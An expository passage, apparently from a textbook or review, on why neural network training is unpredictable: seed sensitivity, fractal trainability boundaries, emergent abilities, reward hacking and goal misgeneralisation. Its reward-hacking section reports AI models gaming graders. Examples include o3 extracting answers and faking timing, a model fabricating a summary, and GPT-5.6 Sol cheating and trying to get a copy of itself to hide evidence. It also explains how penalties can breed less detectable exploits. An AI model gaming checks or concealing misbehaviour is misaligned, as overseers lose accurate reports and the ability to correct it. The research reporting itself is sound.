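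The range of starting weights strongly affected whether a network learned. Few networks failed to learn when their starting weights lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With limits between ±2 and ±4, the share that had still not learned after 50,000 passes varied from 5% to 50%. Rumelhart and colleagues had reported that networks rarely got stuck, and Kolen and Pollack attributed this to the narrow range of starting weights that Rumelhart's group used.

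Kolen and Pollack also made maps by varying two starting weights in small steps and training a network from each of 40,000 starting points. Regions of success and failure were intricately mixed, and enlarging part of a map revealed more detail. For the simpler function OR, they grouped the trained networks by the signs of their nine weights and biases and found 37 groups. Nearly identical starting points could lead to different groups. They thought this sensitivity did not matter to an engineer, who can copy a good set of weights exactly, but that scientists had to record their starting weights so that others could repeat their results.

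Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured the same sensitivity in modern networks. Ordinary repeated runs differ in several random choices at once, so it is hard to tell which of these drives them apart. Kwok and colleagues removed all the differences except one:

1. They chose a network's starting weights.
2. They trained the network up to a chosen moment.
3. They made two copies and changed the weights of one slightly.
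4. They trained both copies to the end with exactly the same examples in the same order, and the same random choices throughout.
5. They measured how different the two finished networks were.

Their main measure was the loss barrier. Imagine a straight line between the two sets of weights, θ and θ′. Each point on it is a blended network, with a share *s* of one and 1 − *s* of the other. The barrier is the largest value, over all *s* between 0 and 1, of

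loss(sθ + (1 − s)θ′) − s · loss(θ) − (1 − s) · loss(θ′)

If the two networks have losses of 0.02 and 0.04, and the worst blend is the halfway one, with a loss of 1.53, the barrier is 1.53 − 0.03 = 1.50. A high barrier means the networks have reached different solutions. A barrier near zero means they lie in the same valley of the loss landscape, however far apart they are. The blended models that Hoy and colleagues tested passed a similar check.

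Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training a 20-layer image classifier was enough to produce a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth the size of the starting weights to produce a barrier.

Two networks can look different just because their hidden units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore rearranged the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. The barrier did not shrink, so the networks had probably learned different functions, though a better matching method might shrink the barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate both reduced the sensitivity, but together they did not eliminate it.

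Fine-tuning is usually more stable because it starts from weights that training has already organised, but a longer first stage of training doesn't always make fine-tuning more repeatable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 training steps. On two of the tasks, the copy with the most training was the most sensitive to small changes. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the language model OLMo on mathematics problems.

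The comparison with a butterfly that changes the weather is only approximate. In a textbook chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, whereas the differences between these networks did not. The pairs also reached similar accuracy, so the accuracy of a run can be predictable even when its solution is not. (Equally accurate networks may still behave differently on new inputs.)

### The boundary between training and divergence

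Small changes to the settings can matter as much as small changes to the weights. For the simple loss w², training converges if the learning rate is below 1 and diverges if it is above 1, so a programmer can predict the result from the rate. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, found a much more complicated boundary between convergence and divergence in a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. He gave the two layers of weights separate learning rates and trained the network on a fine grid of combinations, using the same starting weights and data each time.

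The boundary between the combinations that converged and those that diverged was fractal. When he enlarged part of it, more detail appeared, even at magnifications of over ten billion. He found fractal boundaries in all six versions of the experiment, which included different activation functions, training on small batches, and a map that varied the average starting weight instead of a second learning rate.

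Sohl-Dickstein chose the regions to enlarge by hand, and he notes that some parts of the boundary must be smooth. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the output layer learns, and its behaviour follows a known formula. Far from the boundary, a small change in the learning rate does not turn success into failure. But the best settings are often close to the edge of instability, so developers have a reason to choose settings near it.

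A loss function doesn't have to be complicated to produce such a boundary. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, added a ripple to a simple curve:

f(x) = x² + ε · cos(2πx / λ)

Here ε is the height of the ripple and λ its wavelength. With ε = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.49, a run that starts at x = 1 moves to 0.02 on the first step and to 5.86 on the second. With a learning rate of 0.51, it moves to −0.02 and then to −6.09. The first steps end close together, but the ripple slopes steeply in opposite directions at those two points. Without the ripple, both runs would be within 0.001 of the minimum after two steps.

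Neither of these runs diverges, so the example shows only how sensitive the path is. Liu tested many learning rates by computer and found that the boundary between those that diverge and those that don't was fractal too. For this function, the fractal structure appeared once ε/λ² exceeded about 1/(2π²), or 0.05, the point at which the ripple makes the curve bend downwards in places. In the example, ε/λ² is 20. Real networks also have loss functions that bend both ways, so Liu's result makes Sohl-Dickstein's less surprising, though it doesn't prove that the cause is the same.

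Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the test on a small transformer with 95,973 parameters, which learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. He used one learning rate for the attention layers and another for everything else. An irregular border surrounded a region of stable training and looked statistically similar at steps from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻¹¹. Its fractal dimension varied from place to place, between 1.54 and 1.98. A smooth line has a dimension of 1, and a line tangled enough to fill an area has a dimension of 2.

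Torkamandi counted a run as converged only if its final loss was low, steady and clearly below its early loss, so the border may partly separate good runs from mediocre ones. His model was also tiny by current standards. For developers, success at one setting near the border is weak evidence that a nearby setting will work. They can forecast stability more safely from the middle of a region where every run succeeded.

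### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models perform no better than chance and performance rises well above chance beyond a certain scale. Multi-step reasoning is one example. On this view, there is a real threshold, and results from models below it cannot be used to predict how models above it will perform.

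Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that such jumps might come from the choice of metric. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with a probability of 0.5, it gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time. At 0.8 per token this rises to 11%, at 0.9 to 35% and at 0.95 to 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. Measuring the probability of each token would show the improvement earlier.

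The choice of metric explains some of the jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, still had them under smoother metrics. Both sides have also usually relied on only one or a few runs at each model size. If runs at the same size can differ greatly, a jump between two sizes may be due partly to chance.

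Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, with some networks handling the longer numbers well and others mostly failing. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, one seed produced a sudden jump in scores as the model grew and another produced a nearly straight line, although both had the same data and settings.

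A gradual change in the probability of success can therefore look like a threshold. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 0%:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Medium | 45% | 40.5% | 0% |
| Large | 60% | 54% | 90% |

If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely sequence is two failures followed by a success. This has a chance of about 23% and would wrongly suggest that the ability begins at the large size. The average rises steadily with size, but no actual run matches it. Using the same seed number for every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

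The results on addition also supported part of the threshold view. No network below a minimum size succeeded, and a cluster of successful ones appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied the width. (An attention head is a part of an attention layer that learns its own way of choosing which earlier text to use.) But most runs failed until the networks were well above this minimum, so an experiment with one run per size would have overestimated the minimum.

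Zhao and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing score with a smooth one, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. The two clusters remained, so the all-or-nothing score had not caused them.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of language models that already existed. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With the half-billion-parameter model, the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were as follows:

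| Share of multiple-choice questions in the training data | Result across 80 restarts |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around or above 25%, the score for random guessing |

A model can score below 25% if it doesn't answer in the required format. The split with the 10% mixture therefore mostly reflected whether models had learned to give a valid answer, and less how much they knew. With the same mixture, all 80 restarts of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or more. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in the smaller model when they measured the loss on the answers, but the loss on the training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 restarts.

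This contrast is the best evidence that loss can be predictable when an ability is not. It also counts against a strict version of the claim that models with equal loss have equal abilities. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in full training runs, since the restarts shared most of their weights and much of the small model's original ability had disappeared.

Seeds can also determine which of two rules a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Most six-layer networks applied the correct rule every time in the test, but some always applied the wrong one. Scores varied less among the three-layer networks, which mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

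### When an ability appears during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for chance effects in language models trained from scratch. They used Pythia, a public set of models with copies saved throughout training. It includes ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They recorded the ability as first present in the earliest saved copy for which the correct next token was the model's most likely choice.

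The ability appeared at different times for different seeds, and it never appeared in some of the smaller models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

The probability of the correct token can rise gradually, unlike the all-or-nothing choice of the most likely token, but it also jumped, usually between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, some attention heads shifted from attending about equally to all the earlier tokens to attending to the ones that mattered. Baherwani and colleagues then took a copy from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the later copy. This recovered most of the ability, so learning which tokens to attend to seems to have been the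 main obstacle. They found similar results on three other tasks.

The loss curve can stay smooth through sudden changes like these because the overall loss is an average over a huge number of predictions. Learning one small skill changes few of them, and different skills appear at different times. Baherwani and colleagues designed a simpler task with only 16 values to predict, and in that task each sudden improvement was visible as a drop in the total loss.

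Some abilities don't depend strongly on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models in many configurations, using three seeds for each, and tested their grammar. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the best and worst seeds was 0.020, and in nine cases out of ten it was no more than 0.160. However, three seeds would often miss a rare failure. If one run in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that all three runs succeed.

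### Averages and probabilities

The evidence supports different kinds of forecast for different results:

| Result | Useful forecast before the run | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on text like the training data | A value with a margin of error | Well-tuned small runs, similar data and a moderate increase in size |
| Score on a task that small models can already do | A value, usually with a wider margin | A trend that researchers have checked for that task |
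| Score on a task where runs form two clusters | A probability of success, and a likely score for successful runs | Many seeds |
| Time at which an ability appears | An average and a range | Many seeds, with copies saved during training |
| Stability near the edge of divergence | The share of nearby settings that fail | Many trial runs |

An average is a good forecast when individual runs stay close to it, as they do for loss, but it is misleading when runs form clusters. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found size ranges in which larger models had lower average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful models kept improving. They therefore recommend forecasting the probability of success separately from the performance of successful runs.

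The probability that a training run will produce a particular ability is hard to measure for the largest models. It changes with model size, so a measurement on small models may not apply to large ones, and one full run shows only whether that run succeeded. Retraining part of an existing model from scratch takes less computation than training a new model, but may give a different probability. Once the run is over, the probability matters less to a developer who needs only one good model, because the developer can test that model for the ability, provided they know which ability to test for.

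## Checking whether a high score was earned as intended

A high test score shows that a model has an ability only if the model earned the score in the way the test's designers intended. A high score on the objective that guides a search can mislead in the same way, because the objective stands in for something people want but usually can't calculate directly. The digit reader's loss was a good stand-in, but many objectives are worse, and a search can raise the score on them without producing what people wanted.

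### Why a stronger search finds more loopholes

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Falling turns height into speed, and random changes produce a tall body much more easily than a working set of legs. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

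Speed is a reasonable measure for comparing creatures that walk, but it failed for a kind of creature that Sims had not considered. A search that tries more candidates comes across more of these unforeseen kinds. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a loophole and outscores all the legitimate ones. A search that tries 100 random candidates has a 1% chance of finding such an exploit. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. A real search may need fewer, because it builds on whatever scored well, including a partial exploit.

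### Anecdotes from digital evolution

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score rewards something other than what the researcher wanted | Creatures that fall instead of walking |
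| Unintended debugging | The solution exploits an unknown bug | Creatures that gain speed from a simulator's errors |
| Exceeded expectations | The solution is legitimate but better or stranger than expected | A six-legged robot that walks on its elbows when its feet may not touch the ground |
| Convergence with biology | The result resembles something in nature | Self-copying programs that use their neighbours' code, like parasites |

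Only the first two categories involve reward hacking. Thompson's circuit is in the third, because it did what he had asked for.

Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by exploiting an error in the simulated physics. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The resulting error is much larger for fast movements than for slow ones. For a weight swinging on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is how fast the weight swings and h is the length of the step. If ωh is 0.01, the false gain is 0.01% per step. If the weight swings ten times as fast, the gain is 1% per step. The creatures gained energy from this error by rapidly twitching small body parts.

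Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that set the time step automatically, using shorter steps for robots with more cells because it treated them as less stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells, so the steps were long. During one of these steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robot moved across the ground by vibrating. The researchers had to raise the minimum robot size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the simulator calculated the time step.

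GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment it had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

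These stories show that such exploits happen and how they work, but not how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues call the collection a "greatest hits", and they selected it from accounts that researchers volunteered. It was unlikely to include uneventful runs and could not include exploits that nobody noticed. It therefore isn't evidence that most searches produce exploits, or that evolution produces them more often than gradient descent.

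Researchers at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolution strategy to train a network to play the video game Q*bert. It found a sequence of moves that stopped the game from advancing to the next level while points kept accumulating, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Qiu and colleagues credit averaging over many perturbed networks with making evolution strategies less prone to reward hacking, but averaging did not prevent it here, and a single case is enough to refute a claim that it never happens.

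### Measured rates in language models

Recent studies of language models count how many runs involve reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's model o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs on a general set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, and 100% on one of them. One possible reason is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks, but those tasks may also have been harder.

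In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the running grader for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference to whether it cheated.

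*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, most of them unrelated to programming. In one setting, the model had to complete a series of written tasks, but the file that should have contained an article to summarize was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, which checked only the format of the answers, and then made up a summary.

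They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, and the rate of such exploits was 32% to 170% higher afterwards. Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. Giving models more room to reason before answering also raised the rate for all six models tested, though for three the difference was within the margin of error.

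Reported rates of reward hacking vary widely between studies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven AI agents (language models equipped with tools). Prompts that stressed the validity of the results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. But *BAITBENCH* planted shortcuts in artificial data-analysis tasks, so its figure indicates how often agents take an available shortcut, not how often ordinary work offers one.

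### How cheating affected the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

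In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated these runs:

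| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon. Even the figure of 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counted as success.

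METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied some of those results and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Inspecting the winning solutions

The simplest check is to look at what the search produced. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and at first some scored well just by being tall. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, and some creatures' scores rose nearly tenfold. He found only by watching them that they weren't jumping. Each had a heavy "head" on a long pole. It kicked up its foot and fell head first, which lifted the block that had started lowest far off the ground.

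Inspection works best when the inspector knows the subject. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard measure, but an expert saw at once that such rock formations could not exist.

A strange solution may also be legitimate. Babak Hodjat's system solved a logic problem with seemingly too few rules, and his team suspected a bug in the scoring. They tested the solution on every possible input and found it was always right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system applied them.

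Nobody can read every run of a language model, so METR selected runs for human review by looking for unusually high scores and by having another language model search the records for signs of cheating. METR compared the two methods on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewing the high scores turned up three cases of reward hacking, and the monitoring model found four. Two cases were found by both methods, making five in total. If the methods were independent, a standard estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. But both methods probably find the same obvious cases more easily, so the true number could be higher. METR warned that it might have missed many.

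A model's written reasoning can also reveal an exploit. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, so looking only for such statements would have missed the other 28%.

### Scoring with a second measure

A second measure that the search never used can catch exploits that look convincing. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features while they worked. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test combined all three. The gap is

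Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

If a program passes all the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap is 40 percentage points. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so those tests hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones, but the hidden tests did. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs.

The larger gaps grew by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size (the paper gives both figures). The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap, and in some set-ups the worst cases became worse.

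More capable models had smaller gaps. This is consistent with the argument about stronger searches, since a more capable model can also find legitimate solutions that a weaker one can't. It also suggests a problem with the measure. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, but a programmer who honestly tries to connect the features and fails will also produce a gap. A gap shows that the visible score is too high, but someone has to read the program to find out why.

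A second measure also does not reveal an exploit that raises both scores. If developers keep choosing the version that does best on the hidden tests, those tests gradually become part of the objective.

Mathematics allows a particularly strong second check, because the search produces a definite mathematical object that people can check exactly afterwards. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon" caused by leaky verifiers, which are scoring programs that accept invalid solutions. For example, a verifier that checks a condition at 1,000 points may accept a formula that violates it between them. For one of the 67 problems, other AI systems proved that AlphaEvolve's construction was correct and put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

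### Changing the simulator or grader

If a solution depends on a flaw in the simulator, changing the simulator should lower its score. Halving the time step in the spring example roughly halves the false energy gained per second, so a twitching swimmer should slow down while a legitimate one should hardly change speed. Robert Feldt's evolved controllers for braking aircraft applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. Rerunning them in a simulator that could store larger numbers would have lowered their score and exposed the flaw.

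This check finds a flaw only if the change affects it. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out. The next results violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Changing the grader can greatly reduce successful exploits by language models. In Thaman's study, simple changes to the test environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. But models that almost never used exploits on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks may be misleading.

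Closing loopholes doesn't remove a model's tendency to look for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 programming tasks in an environment designed so that the answers could not leak. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 still tried to obtain the answer on some of the tasks, mostly the hardest ones. Gui interprets this as a shortcut learned in training environments where answers did leak. This is plausible, but the experiment observed only finished models, so it could not test what had happened in training.

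Low scores need checking too, because a stricter grader can reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from public software projects can be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular change rather than allow for every valid solution.

### Comparing the score with the outcome

The most direct check is whether high-scoring results do what people need. NASA's engineers, for example, measured the evolved antenna in a test chamber instead of relying on the simulator.

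In a study of coding agents, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three public software projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent when they review changes, so METR also gave them changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points higher on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

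Most of these changes did not necessarily involve reward hacking. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the software and some did not solve the problem. Comparing scores with outcomes catches all of these failures but doesn't separate exploits from ordinary mistakes. Human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, but the models had no chance to do so. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

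Checking outcomes is slow and expensive, and for some systems the outcome is known too late to prevent harm. Reviewers can also be fooled. If developers train a model on reviewers' approval, approval becomes the new objective, and training may reward answers that only look convincing.

### When penalties hide the problem

Once developers can detect an exploit, they might penalise it in training. METR warns that this can also reward exploits that are harder to detect. Suppose a legitimate answer earns 6 points and an exploit earns 10, and a monitor deducts 10 points whenever it catches an exploit. If it catches 90% of crude exploits but only 10% of subtle ones, crude exploits earn 1 point on average and subtle ones earn 9, so training favours subtle exploits over legitimate answers. The number of detected exploits would then fall sharply even if the model cheated just as often. METR cites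 OpenAI research in which training against exploits sometimes led models to cheat in less detectable ways, though METR would like to see more experiments.

Charles Ofria had a similar problem in an experiment from Lehman and colleagues' collection. He was studying how self-copying programs coped with mutations and wanted to stop them from copying faster. After each mutation, he tested the new program in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs.

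Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but programs now survived by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

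METR suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then correcting the scoring program so that they no longer raise the score. This is harder than adding a penalty because developers have to understand each flaw well enough to remove it. It may also prevent wider harm, since a model that learns to hack rewards can behave badly in other situations.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which reduced the pressure to conceal its intentions there. But in some incidents OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.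 Outside testers can't rule this out with an ordinary pre-release evaluation, and would need extensive access to the developer's internal systems.

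## Testing how the system behaves on new inputs

A model can reach its test score in the way its designers intended and still behave badly on inputs unlike those in the test. Developers can find such behaviour by trying new kinds of input, but they have to choose which kinds to try and can never try them all.

### What the training data leave open

Suppose the training examples are the three points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The formula f(x) = x fits them all. So does

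g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the extra term is zero at each of the three points. Between the examples the two formulas roughly agree: at x = 1.5, f gives 1.5 and g gives 1.125. At x = 10, f gives 10 and g gives 730. A fourth example could rule out g, but infinitely many other formulas would still fit. Which one a search returns depends on the form of the solution, the starting point and the training procedure. Researchers call the resulting preferences inductive biases.

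The digit reader learned from 50,000 images. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶. Most of these are noise, but the training data also don't determine how the network will respond to some ordinary images.

Pixels in the corners of the digit images are white in every training example, so their value is always 0. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weights leading from these pixels, and they keep their random starting values. The test images have white corners too, so these weights do not affect the test score. But they matter if a faulty scanner leaves a dark patch covering 50 such pixels. If the starting weights typically have a size of about 1, the patch raises or lowers each hidden unit's total by about √50, or 7. That is enough to switch many sigmoid units fully on or off, so the network's answer then depends largely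 on the random seed that set the starting weights.

Weight decay would shrink these unused weights and remove this particular problem, but a programmer would need a reason other than the test score to choose it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. If developers choose only by performance on that test data, they get an arbitrary one of these models, even when another would work much better in use.

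A more familiar kind of failure comes from misleading patterns in the training data. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did help to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model with the best possible score would have used them. D'Amour and colleagues argue that models trained in the same way should share this kind of defect, whereas under underspecification their defects differ.

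They used this difference to detect underspecification. They trained the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and checked that the ordinary test scores stayed about the same. They then ran stress tests, each of which examines a particular aspect of a model's behaviour. A similar drop in every model's score suggests a mismatch between training and use, while scores that vary widely between models suggest underspecification. They found this wide variation in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records.

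Their stress tests were of three types, which would look like this for the digit reader:

| Type | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Compares scores for different groups within the ordinary test data | Census employees against high-school students |
| Shifted | Collects or creates test data that differ in a known way | Digits from another scanner |
| Contrastive | Changes one input and checks how the answer changes | The same digit moved one pixel to the left |

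In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A developer who had trained only one copy and seen its ordinary test score would have had no reason to expect either extreme.

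The effect has not gone away: in the 2026 grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the seed likewise decided which rule a network learned.

Researchers can also bring out underspecification deliberately. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that birds in photographs usually appear in natural surroundings, so a network can label most of them correctly from either the bird or the background. The two approaches give different answers for a bird in a city street. To find such alternative approaches, Teney and colleagues trained several models at once and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the input. This produced three models that gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures but relied on different visual clues.

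They conclude that the ordinary test score can't identify which model will do best on new kinds of input unless people add an assumption. For birds, that assumption might be that shape matters more than background, while for traffic signs it could be sensible to favour colour over shape.

Variation between seeds also weakens ordinary comparisons. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, examined claims that one medical-imaging method outperforms another. Earlier studies suggested that the scores of a single method typically vary by about 1 percentage point from seed to seed. For methods A and B, they added this variation, δ, to the usual uncertainty from a limited test set:

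SE² = SE_test² + δ_A² + δ_B²

SE is the standard error of the measured difference. When δ is 1 point for both methods, SE can't fall below 1.4 points, however large the test set. Even at that minimum, a method that leads by 1 point has about a 24% chance of being no better than its rival. In simulations, researchers needed a lead of more than 3 points to be confident that one method was better. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of seed variation may be too high for larger test sets, because they came from sets of only 16 to 188 cases.

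### The CoinRun agent

When a system acts in an environment, its training data may leave open which goal it learns to pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. A character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, received a reward only for getting the coin.

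Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still moved skilfully past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend.

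In every training level, going to the coin and going to the end of the level produced the same reward, so the reward could not steer the search toward one rather than the other. The agent's behavior is not reward hacking, because the scoring was correct and the agent earned its training reward as planned.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. The larger the share of these levels, the less often the agents ran past the coin. The fix was simple once someone had noticed that the coin had always been at the end of the level. Developers of more complicated systems have to anticipate such coincidences or find them by testing.

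The word "goal" may overstate what the experiment established. An agent with a rule like "move right when the way is clear" would behave in much the same way without representing the end of the level. Tests with the end of the level in a different place could help distinguish these explanations, which matters for predicting what the agent will do next.

### Emergent misalignment

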